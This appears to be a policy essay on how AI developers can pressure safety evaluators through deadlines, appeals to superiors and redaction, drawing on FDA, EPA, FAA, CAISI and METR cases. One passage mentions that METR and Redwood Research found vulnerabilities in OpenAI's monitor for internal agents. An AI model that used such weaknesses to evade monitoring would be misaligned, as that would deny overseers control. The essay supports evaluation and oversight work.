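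The reviewers still had some power. In January, officials delayed the review of two drugs in the program, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death. By November the FDA had granted 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. It is too early to tell whether those 12 will have more safety problems than other drugs, and 12 is too few to show a modest difference.

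*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the FDA has shelved the program, though the health department disputes this. The agency has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May, and career scientists are again overseeing the timelines of the nine drugs still in the program.

### How long AI evaluators get

AI evaluators work to far shorter timetables than drug reviewers normally do. METR had only four weeks of testing in the spring and Transluce only six weeks at OpenAI, though neither was working toward a particular model's release. When a release is close, evaluators can have much less time. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos within a week, which is probably too short for the institute's slowest manual tests.

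In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer ten and still be within the framework.

Even the full 30 days is less time than it sounds. The figures below are invented, except for the week allowed for the developer's comments, which matches the notice METR gave companies in the spring. The last column shows the effect of the evaluator losing access to the model for a week.

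| Stage | Planned days | Days with a week of failed access |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up accounts and adapting the tests to the model | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting for access to work | 0 | 7 |
| Testing | 12 | 5 |
| Analysis and writing | 6 | 6 |
| Developer's comments | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

Less than half the window goes to testing even when everything works. The other stages take 18 days in total, so an evaluator with 18 days or fewer would have to shorten one of them to do any testing. When access fails, all the lost time comes out of testing, because evaluators can't analyze results faster to make up for an outage. An outage that takes up 23% of the window therefore removes 58% of the testing time.

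The developer also has to repair any fault in the evaluator's access. It might do this as quickly as it can, but a slow repair doesn't delay its release. The evaluator can't easily tell whether a delay is due to a real technical problem or to the developer giving the repair low priority, and the effect on the report is the same.

Mistakes found near the end of the window cause a different problem. Suppose that on day 29 of 30 the developer points out a mistake in a test that takes three days to rerun. The evaluator can publish a score that might be wrong or leave it out. A careful evaluator will often leave it out, and the developer gets a milder report without having made a threat or a false claim.

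Embedded evaluators are less exposed to this because they can start long before a release. But they still have an end date, and a developer can use up part of their time by answering slowly.

### The case for deadlines

Removing deadlines altogether would be a mistake. Waiting a year for a good drug harms a sick person, though this harm is harder to see than the harm from a bad drug. A reviewer who expects blame only for approving bad drugs will tend to be too cautious. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that strict approval standards can deprive patients of helpful treatments and reduce the number of drugs that companies develop.

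The 1992 act got drugs to patients faster. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. Some of this was probably due to extra staff, since the FDA's drug center more than doubled in size between 1981 and 2005. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. They worry that the incentives came to favor speed too much, because everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, while the results of a rushed decision take years to appear.

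Fast drug approval doesn't always require a special political program, either. One of the last voucher drugs approved, a treatment for pancreatic cancer, moved at a pace typical of breakthrough cancer drugs under the FDA's existing procedures.

The case for a deadline is at least as strong for AI. A report that arrives six months after a release may describe a model the developer has already replaced. Delay would also postpone the benefits of useful models. And as long as access is voluntary, few developers would agree to an evaluation with no end date, so without a deadline there may be no evaluation at all. It makes more sense to change how the deadline works than to remove it.

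### Changing the clock

The simplest change is to set a minimum access period. If a government asked for at least 30 days, a developer could no longer offer ten and describe the result as a government evaluation. The right length would depend on the model. A small update might need a week, while a much more capable system could need months, particularly if evaluators have to build new tests for it. Drug review is a poor guide because regulators set shorter deadlines for the drugs that promise the greatest improvement, whereas the AI models that developers most want to release quickly may need the longest evaluations.

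A longer window would not stop work from piling up at the end. Drug approvals bunched before the deadline whether it was six, ten or twelve months. A minimum period would work better if the developer's comments were due on a fixed date, early enough to leave time to rerun a test.

Stopping the clock when access fails addresses the developer's incentives more directly. In the example above, a week without access would move the end of the window from day 30 to day 37 and restore all 12 days of testing. The developer would then lose a day for each day it took to restore access. Similarly, the FDA can already refuse to start reviewing an incomplete application, and its extension for an unlisted factory makes the company bear the delay it caused.

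The rule would need to define failure, or evaluators could stop the clock whenever they fell behind. Failed logins, unanswered requests for agreed documents, and usage limits too low to run the planned tests would be reasonable grounds if both sides could see the same log. A bug in the evaluator's software would not count. The total extension might also need a limit, just as the FDA allows only one extension for amendments in each round.

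The larger difficulty is that stopping the clock delays a release only if the developer has agreed to wait or the law requires it. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer could still release the model on day 30. The log would show that testing was unfinished, which would embarrass the developer but have no other consequence.

A standard finding of "insufficient time to conclude" would be the easiest change to adopt, because evaluators would need permission only where the developer controls publication. Without this option, an evaluator who runs out of time may write that the tests found no serious problem, and many readers will conclude that the model is safe. The finding would not delay a release, but it would keep readers from counting an unfinished test as a pass.

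A nervous evaluator with strong evidence of a dangerous ability might also prefer to report that time ran out, because that annoys the developer much less. The evaluation body should therefore decide in advance when this finding applies. It could list the planned tests before access begins and use the finding for any risk where the evaluators completed less than, say, three-quarters of them. In the example with a week of failed access, the evaluators had five of the planned 12 days, so the finding would probably apply automatically. The report should still give the results of every completed test.

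## Appeals to superiors and politicians

A company that can't persuade a reviewer can go to the reviewer's boss, or to a politician with influence over the boss. Such an appeal, or escalation, may lead a superior to override the reviewer's recommendation.

Most of the protections in the model of how an evaluator decides can't stop a superior from overriding the evaluator. A reviewer with a secure job and no prospect of working for the company may report a finding in full, and a superior may still change it afterward.

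Companies still need a way to appeal, because reviewers make mistakes and a stubborn one could otherwise block a good product indefinitely. In a fair appeal, the company presents its evidence, the reviewer can respond, and whoever decides explains the decision. The process becomes unfair when managers settle the dispute privately with the company and give the file to a more accommodating reviewer.

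### New chemicals at the EPA

The EPA assesses the hazards of new chemicals before they go on sale in the United States. Its scientists often have almost no test data, so they predict a chemical's effects from those of a similar one. Choosing a different chemical for comparison can remove a hazard from the assessment, so companies have a lot to dispute.

In June 2021 four of these scientists complained to the EPA's inspector general, with the help of PEER, the alliance of government staff. They alleged that managers had altered assessments to make chemicals look safer. The Intercept (2021) published their accounts, which internal emails and meeting summaries supported. In January 2020 Martin Phillips, a chemist, had assessed a cleaning product with an ingredient that caused birth defects and miscarriages in rats. The company objected to the warning this would require. The day after Phillips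 finished, a company representative who had recently worked in his division met his supervisor and several colleagues, but Phillips was not invited. A day later, a new assessment that omitted the birth defects and miscarriages appeared in the EPA's computer system. Phillips complained and got some of the information restored, but the safety data sheet that informs workers of the risks never included the warning.

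His colleague Elyse Osterweil went through a slower version of this with a chemical that she thought could cause severe developmental harm. The sequence below comes from a later article in The Intercept:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From June 2020 | The company disputes Osterweil's draft, and its consultant repeatedly calls the EPA. A manager tells her that the company is considering a lawsuit and that they may have to "lawyer up." |
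| August 2020 | The case becomes "hair on fire," the division's term for urgent cases in which a company disputes a hazard. |
| November 2020 | The consultant, a former EPA employee, arranges a meeting with one of Osterweil's superiors, who is a personal friend. |
| December 21, 2020 | While Osterweil is away, a new assessment dismissing the hazard appears in the system. Her supervisor asks for quick handling because "the submitter is anxious." |
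| June 2021 | After the scientists complain, the EPA changes the assessment again and now finds that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. It still allows the chemical onto the market. |

The supervisor's email shows that she was thinking about the company's impatience, but it doesn't show what the consultant had asked for. Phillips wasn't at his colleagues' meeting with the company, so he couldn't know what happened there either. In both cases the timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company got the conclusion changed. Sarah Gallagher's case involved no known contact with a company. She refused to remove every reference to hazards from her assessment of a spray coating for cars, and within hours managers had reassigned that chemical and all but one of her other cases.

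Investigators for the EPA Office of Inspector General could question managers and read official notes of calls with companies, so the office's *Report of Investigation* (2024) gives a more precise, though also more ambiguous, account of one dispute. A scientist, whose name the office removed, had classified a chemical as toxic to reproduction based on a study of a substance the body makes from it. The scientist had rejected a comparison with another chemical because researchers had tested that one in peanut oil, which might have masked its effects.

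On January 31, 2020, the office's deputy director called the draft "disappointing" and questioned this choice. The company objected to the classification in February. The office's senior science adviser told the company in a July call that it was "raising valid points," and in August that the EPA would remove the reproductive hazard. The final assessment, in February 2021, used the chemical tested in oil.

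The adviser promised the company a change six months before the assessment was final. But the deputy director complained before the company's recorded objection, so the change might have happened anyway. The adviser testified that he disagreed with the scientist about the oil tests, and the adviser may have been right.

The office had no procedure for settling such disputes. The deputy director and the adviser edited assessments but did not manage the scientists, and nobody ordered the scientists to accept the edits, so drafts went back and forth. Companies could also send new material at any time, and the office had to consider it. A typical case went through two or three rounds, and cases moved faster when scientists identified fewer hazards.

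A company could therefore slow a case down by objecting, and managers could then hold the delay against the scientist. Managers were under heavy pressure to clear a backlog. Since 2016, the law had required a full assessment of every new chemical within 90 days. The division had previously done full assessments for about a fifth of new chemicals, and it got no extra staff. One of Osterweil's performance reviews included the complaint that her missed deadlines had led several companies to contact the agency. This is some of the clearest evidence that company complaints reached a reviewer's personal record.

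Some of the pressure came from political appointees, one of whom complained that particular scientists were slow. The appointees wanted the backlog cleared, and they might have wanted this without any company asking.

*Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* (Borst, 2024) reports that five scientists had alleged mistreatment by 2024. PEER's *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks* (2024) reports that the inspector general found managers had retaliated against three of them. The scientist in the peanut oil dispute had received a lower performance rating and been transferred out of new chemicals. In a separate *Report of Investigation* (2024), the inspector general found that another scientist had received a lower rating and no award. That scientist had refused to describe an effect on fetuses as an effect on their mothers, and managers and scientists who met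 to discuss it agreed with the refusal. The senior science adviser then suggested letting the scientist write up the assessment and building a record of the scientist's performance.

The manager who lowered the first scientist's rating said it reflected overall performance, including the ability to meet deadlines. Another manager denied any retaliatory motive for the transfer and said that more senior managers had made the final decision. The inspector general rejected several of the scientists' other claims, including some about unsuccessful job applications. The findings concern how managers treated the scientists and don't establish whose assessments were right or how much of the pressure began with companies.

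The scientists' appeal went much worse than the companies' appeals. Phillips's assessment changed a day after the company's meeting, whereas the scientists waited more than three years for the inspector general's report. Within a day of the scientists' first complaint, an official had sent it, with their names, to everyone it mentioned.

At a meeting in November 2020, managers looking for a quicker way to override staff asked software contractors for a button that would let a designated person close every open scientific discussion on an urgent case. The Intercept, which obtained a recording of the meeting, could not establish whether the contractors built it. In October 2021, the EPA announced an overhaul of the New Chemicals Division and a new senior post for a science policy adviser, The Intercept reported.

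### Peter Marks and Elevidys

Elevidys is Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's center for biological products, approved it in 2023 and widened the approval in 2024. Both times he overrode his reviewers, but he did it openly and explained why.

In 2023 the clinical, statistical and clinical pharmacology teams all recommended against approving Elevidys, according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta’s Elevidys*. A committee of outside advisers had voted 8 to 6 in favor. In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks agreed with his reviewers that the main trial showed no benefit for its participants as a whole, or for six- and seven-year-olds, but he disagreed about younger children. Treated four- and five-year-olds improved by 4.3 points on a movement scale, compared with 1.9 points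 for those on a placebo. The treated children's scores also correlated with how much of the therapy's protein their muscles made, although there were only eight such children.

Marks conceded that the trial's designers had not planned to test this age group separately. A group chosen after the trial can appear to benefit by chance, and the reviewers considered the evidence insufficient. Marks argued that less certainty was acceptable because the disease was serious and irreversible and young children might miss their only opportunity to benefit.

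Peter Marks told Sarepta in a teleconference that the age limit was not negotiable, according to Pink Sheet's *Elevidys’ Age-Restricted Indication Not Negotiable, CBER’s Peter Marks Told Sarepta*. Their known contact doesn't suggest that he was doing the company a favor. He did put some pressure on his reviewers by urging them to consider videos of patients before and after treatment. Pink Sheet's *Let’s Go To The Video* reports that they looked at the videos and still found the evidence inadequate.

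A larger trial then tested the treatment in 125 boys aged four to seven. After a year, treated boys had done only 0.65 points better than those on a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Among the four- and five-year-olds, the gap was 1.3 points, compared with 2.4 in the earlier trial, and it was not statistically significant.

In his 2024 memo, Marks acknowledged that the trial had missed its main goal but found other results compelling. For example, compared with the placebo group, treated boys improved their time to get up from the floor by 0.64 seconds and their ten-meter time by 0.42 seconds. The FDA had approved two other Duchenne drugs based on similar timed tests. Marks extended the approval to almost all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk, although he had movement scores for only six patients in that group.

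This was a much bolder decision than the first. In 2023 Marks had worried that an ineffective gene therapy could prevent older children from receiving a better one later, because they would develop antibodies against it. A year later he approved Elevidys for them on fairly thin evidence.

The reviewers recorded their own view in *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum* (Singer and Wang, 2024), which they completed three days before the FDA's deadline. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes the clinical review's statement that Marks was approving the application "by overriding" his staff, and calls the statement disturbing.

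The FDA later asked Sarepta to suspend distribution of Elevidys over safety concerns. This doesn't show that the reviewers were right, because they and Marks had agreed about safety and disagreed about whether the therapy worked. The memos also contain no evidence that Sarepta obtained either approval by appealing to the reviewers' superiors. A superior can override staff simply because he interprets the data differently and gives more weight to the harm of refusing a treatment.

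### Boeing and the FAA

The US House transportation committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. In its September 2020 final report, the committee's Democratic majority described cases in which Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

One dispute was over the MAX's rudder cables. FAA specialists feared that fragments from a bursting engine could cut the cables and cause the pilots to lose control, so they wanted Boeing to protect the cables better. Boeing replied that a redesign would be impractical so late in the plane's development, and raised concerns about its resources and schedule. FAA managers accepted Boeing's design. In another dispute, FAA specialists objected after Boeing removed some of the lightning protection from the wings of its 787. Boeing appealed, and managers approved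 the change.

The link between the company and the override is clearer here than in the EPA cases, because Boeing openly appealed to the managers and won. This does not prove an improper motive. The managers officially held that the designs met the safety rules, and Boeing could cite the long service record of earlier 737s and the 787's other layers of lightning protection. Neither dispute concerned MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes, so the crashes don't show that the engineers were right about the cables or the wings.

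Boeing's concern about its schedule is more troubling. It has no bearing on whether a cable would survive an engine failure, but such arguments influence managers more than they influence engineers. AI developers will have many of them, since a week's delay to a major model can be very expensive.

### CAISSI and the White House

At CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, the pressure in 2026 has come from politicians. In April the Trump administration hired Collin Burns to run the center and dismissed him within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that officials forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was fighting with the administration.

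His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he resigned as Washington was rethinking its oversight of the most advanced models. Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent agency, became acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The center still had no permanent head in November.

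The center has also stopped publishing its findings. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

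The administration has been just as secretive about the testing rules. It finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give a nonprofit key documents about the framework, despite an agreement they had reached after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

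According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources for this claim were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Some people think closeness to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and that its findings might also reach people with the power to act on them. This is reasonable, because even an independent center is not much use if it cannot afford to test the latest models properly. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

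But the informality is a problem even if the closeness is not. An evaluator with a formal chain of command knows who can overrule a finding and can ask for the decision in writing. If a White House aide suggests softer wording in a phone call, the evaluator may not know whether the suggestion is an instruction, and there may be no record of it. And while the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot compare its reports with what its evaluators found, which makes it less likely that anyone would expose a softened report.

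All of this is political pressure. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the tech industry, but there is no public evidence that a developer asked for any of these changes. Some of the known facts suggest that none did. Burns was reportedly dismissed because he had worked for a developer, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. A developer could still take advantage of the new arrangement, since a political office may be easier to persuade than technical experts.

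### Contact logs and meetings

The simplest protection against private appeals is a log of contacts between the company and the reviewer's superiors. In the peanut oil dispute, official notes showed that the adviser had promised the company a change, while the deputy director's email showed that she had objected to the draft first. Such records can clear managers of suspicion as well as expose them.

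But people can easily evade a log. The EPA scientists said that some managers regularly talked to companies by cellphone and encouraged them to avoid email, which the public can request. The agency had also removed records of its meetings with manufacturers from its website. A log would have to cover phone calls and private meetings, and managers would have to report each contact to the reviewer promptly, perhaps within a day. They should also record what the company asked for and what evidence it offered, because the reviewer would learn almost nothing from an entry such as "discussed draft".

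AI evaluators exchange too many messages with developers to log them all, as SecureBio's long exchange with Anthropic shows. Logging contacts that bypass the evaluator, along with any request to change a finding, would be enough.

The same rule should apply to private evaluation bodies. A developer's executive who called METR's leadership about an evaluator's draft would be escalating much as a chemical company does when it calls an EPA manager. METR's leadership might find the pressure harder to resist, because METR needs the developer's agreement for its next evaluation.

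Reviewers should also have the right to attend meetings about their findings. With that right, Phillips could have answered the company's objections before anyone replaced his assessment. But attendance should be optional, because a manager can use compulsory attendance as a threat. In 2019 an EPA manager who wanted three scientists to delete a cancer hazard told them that they could "defend when the companies come in." A reviewer who doesn't want to face the company should be able to send a colleague or a written answer.

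It also helps to send new evidence back to the reviewer before a superior decides. Under FDA regulations, when a company appeals to a reviewer's superior, the superior must decide on the basis of the existing file, and any new information goes back to the lower level for another look. With a similar rule for AI evaluation, a developer couldn't show the head of an AI safety institute a new test result and get a finding changed the same afternoon. The extra review would add a few days, so an institute with a 30-day window would need to set an early deadline for appeals.

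### Written reasons and outside publication

Because Marks explained his overrides in memos, readers can see which results he relied on, what he conceded, and how his argument changed between 2023 and 2024. The FDA lists his first memo with the approval letters on its *ELEVIDYS* page, so anyone can check his reasoning against the data. Nobody could do this for the assessments that EPA managers replaced without telling the scientists who wrote them, or for the undocumented overrides in the FDA's voucher program.

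However, putting his reasons in writing did not stop Marks from overriding his reviewers again on weaker evidence. A superior who has already decided can usually find a respectable argument for the decision. A requirement to give written reasons is more likely to deter an override without one, such as an override meant only to placate an angry company.

Outsiders also need the reviewer's original version, ideally with the reviewer's written objection. PEER (2021) asked for an audit of the EPA assessments that managers had altered. Such an audit is possible only if the agency keeps its drafts. The EPA told the National Archives (2022) that it had kept every draft of three disputed assessments.

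An AI safety institute could adopt this rule with little extra work. Whoever changes an adverse finding would write a page giving the original wording, the new wording, the evidence for the change and the name of the person who decided on it. The institute would keep the page with the evaluator's draft and publish both where security allows.

These records are of little use to the public if the government can block publication, as the Trump administration reportedly did at CAISI. Congress could take that decision away from the Commerce Department and the White House. For example, a law could require the center to publish each finding within a fixed period unless a separate board agreed to withhold it. The board would sometimes have good reason to, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers. It could still announce how many reports it had withheld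 and the general reason for each.

American aviation has a precedent for this in the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and publishes its findings independently of the FAA and the Transportation Department. The board was once part of that department, but Congress separated them in the 1970s so that the board could freely criticize other agencies. It has kept publishing for half a century, so the idea is workable, but it would be harder to copy for AI. The president appoints the board's members, and an AI board chosen the same way might be no more independent of the White House than CAISI is now. The safety board also starts its work after an accident, whereas an AI board would often have to decide while a developer was waiting to release its model.

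## Claims of competitive harm and control over publication

A developer that wants a finding changed or part of a report removed can argue that rivals will otherwise benefit. This can mean that an adverse finding or a late release will give customers or the technical lead to a competitor, or that publishing the evidence behind a finding will show competitors how the developer's systems work.

A claim of competitive harm has no bearing on whether a finding is true. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can break into poorly defended networks, and the developer replies that it will lose its largest customers if the release is delayed by a month. Whoever decides on the release should take that loss seriously, but it doesn't change what the model can do, so the evaluator has no reason to reword the finding. A claim of control over publication doesn't affect the truth of the finding either,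 only what readers may see. But an evaluator who accepts it can end up publishing the finding without most of the evidence for it.

An individual evaluator can rarely check either claim. Checking the first would require knowing when rivals will release their next models, how good those models will be and how many customers would switch. Checking the second would require knowing what rivals already know. Someone who tests models for several developers might recognize a supposed secret as something a rival already does, but a non-disclosure agreement with the rival would forbid them from saying so.

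The two kinds of mistake also have very different consequences for the evaluator. Wrongly accepting a claim of secrecy makes the report less detailed, which few people notice, while wrongly rejecting one may lead to a leaked secret, a broken contract and a lawsuit. This risk adds to L, the loss from retaliation in the model of the evaluator's choice, even if the developer never makes a threat.

### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

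METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best public example of the second claim. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. The team did not try the company's unreleased models and had not asked to, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out.

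METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. It used that right, and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away what they covered. Sorted by question, the evidence divides roughly like this:

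| Question | What readers can see | What readers cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is Anthropic improving its models? | METR's estimate of about two times, and a benchmark index rising 1.9 times as fast as before | Key intermediate measures, and estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power) |
| How much of the speedup is due to AI? | METR's guess of perhaps 80% | Figures for individual stages of training |
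| Will it continue? | Researchers' remarks about early signs of AI making more independent contributions | Details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |

The single figure of 1.9 makes the public evidence look stronger than it is. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably conclude that the speedup was small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence.

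That may be right, but METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. The redactions stopped readers from checking METR's arithmetic, and they also stopped other scientists from examining the same evidence and disagreeing about what it meant.

The redactions do not seem to have hidden a dispute between Anthropic and METR. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had earlier written that many of those conclusions matched his own.

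Anthropic's August risk report is a clearer example of withheld text changing what readers would think. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's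 early warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that a willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR criticized the redactions anyway, writing that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

The developer's control also went beyond redaction. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. Readers know about the gap only because METR mentioned it.

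### What the publication terms allow

Anthropic described its terms for the embedded METR team in October, three weeks before METR's report appeared. Boero's (2026) headline for *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* said the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. EconoTimes was more careful and stressed the redactions Anthropic could still require.

The main sets of terms compare as follows:

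| Terms | What the developer can remove | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, published November 2025 | Anything, because testers need written approval to publish | The terms themselves are confidential |
| Anthropic's terms for the embedded METR team, announced October 2026 | Information in set categories | No veto over publication |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | METR can disclose that redactions occurred and whether findings depend on them |
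| OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced November 2026 | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

The right Anthropic used in November was broader than the one it had described in October. The difference may be innocent, since METR's assessment began two months before the announcement and may have run under an older agreement.

However, the October terms might not have produced a much fuller report. Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as examples of commercially sensitive material. A study of how quickly a company trains better models consists largely of such information, so withholding even this narrow category could remove most of the report. Anthropic also wrote in October that evaluators would "share evidence and reasoned conclusions." In November, METR shared its main conclusions but less than half of the evidence it considered most informative.

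How much OpenAI can remove depends on how its agreements define "confidential". In the 2025 excerpts, the term covered the tester's own work product. If the new agreements keep that definition, OpenAI can remove about as much as Anthropic could. Transluce and Apollo Research at least secured the right to tell readers about limits on what they could see or report.

Delaying a report is often milder than redacting it, because readers eventually get everything. But a delayed report on a model's training may appear after the model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it. An assessor can refuse a request for delay, though refusing may annoy a company whose agreement the assessor needs for the next round of work.

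### The case for public evidence

Six weeks before the assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. If evaluators publish only a verdict, readers therefore have to trust a judgment that other experts might not share. Publishing the evidence would let readers form their own view of the hard scientific questions, though they would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying.

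Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to do privately because of legal and social obstacles to sharing with competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from speed, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

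The last of these matters most for evaluators under pressure. In the model, public evidence raises q, the chance that someone exposes a softened report. It also protects an evaluator who has resisted pressure, because a developer that attacks the finding has to address evidence everyone can see. Redacting that evidence removes both effects.

The first benefit Cotra names is that companies learn from each other, which Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent. How far these aims conflict depends largely on what the companies would learn. Learning a better way to monitor AI agents makes a rival safer, while learning a better training method speeds up its AI development. The hard cases involve evidence that is useful for both safety and competition. For example, an estimate of algorithmic progress helps the public judge how soon AI might largely run its own development, but a rival can also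 use it to judge how much improvement is left to find.

According to Brinsa, the Associated Press reported a post in which McCandlish defended the redactions on these grounds. He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a better argument than an ordinary trade-secret claim. Dario Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, and if AI progress is dangerously fast, spreading the methods behind it harms everyone.

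The competitive-harm argument covers almost anything a rival could use, and it always favors the company making it. Anthropic also had other reasons for discretion. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A company in that position might want to keep internal forecasts private whether or not a rival could learn anything from them. There is no evidence that this influenced the redactions, but an evaluator looking at a blacked-out forecast couldn't rule it out.

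Developers have a stronger case when they say that details would help attackers than when they claim competitive harm. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. Publishing instructions for evading a monitor before its owner has repaired it would be reckless. Evaluators can also judge this kind of claim fairly well, because the person who found a vulnerability knows what an attacker could do with it. It's much harder for them to know what a competitor would do with a training statistic.

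Cotra accepts that some redaction to protect intellectual property is unavoidable. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepted them if they were necessary to get it at all. Accepting redactions on those terms is reasonable for a first assessment of this kind, but as a permanent arrangement it would let a developer justify any redaction.

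### Two legal models

American law has dealt with similar claims for decades, and two parts of it pull in opposite directions.

The stricter model comes from chemical regulation. Companies that send information to the EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act can ask the agency to keep it confidential, and for many years they did so freely. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals included some information the company claimed was confidential.

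Congress tightened the rules in 2016. A company must now state that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that others could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering. For many kinds of information, the company must also justify the claim in writing when submitting it. The EPA has to review nearly all claims about a chemical's identity and a representative sample of at least 25% of the others, normally within 90 days. Protection generally lasts ten years unless the company renews the claim with a new justification. If the EPA rejects a claim, it must notify the company before releasing the information, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

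Two of the exceptions are especially relevant to AI. Companies generally cannot keep health and safety studies confidential, which stops them from calling evidence of a hazard a trade secret. But the law still protects details of how a company makes a chemical, even when they appear in a safety study, and it does not require companies to justify confidentiality claims about manufacturing processes.

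*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 Supreme Court case, supports the opposite conclusion. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the government under the Freedom of Information Act how much each store had received in food stamp payments. The act exempts confidential commercial information. Since 1974, many courts had allowed the government to withhold such information only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get similar information in future. The trial court ruled for the newspaper because it found that releasing the figures might cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm.

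The Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three. It held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner need not show substantial harm. The other three justices, in an opinion by Justice Breyer, would have required some genuine harm to the owner's business, though not substantial harm.

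For AI, the ruling mainly affects CAISI, because the act does not apply to private bodies such as METR. If a developer gives the center internal test results under a promise of confidentiality, a journalist who requests them will probably not get them, even if releasing them would do the developer little harm. The ruling may have changed less than it seems to, because the federal appeals court in Washington had already given similar protection to information that companies volunteered. Congress also amended the act in 2016 so that agencies may withhold a record only if they foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects. Some judges have read this as restoring part of the requirement to show harm.

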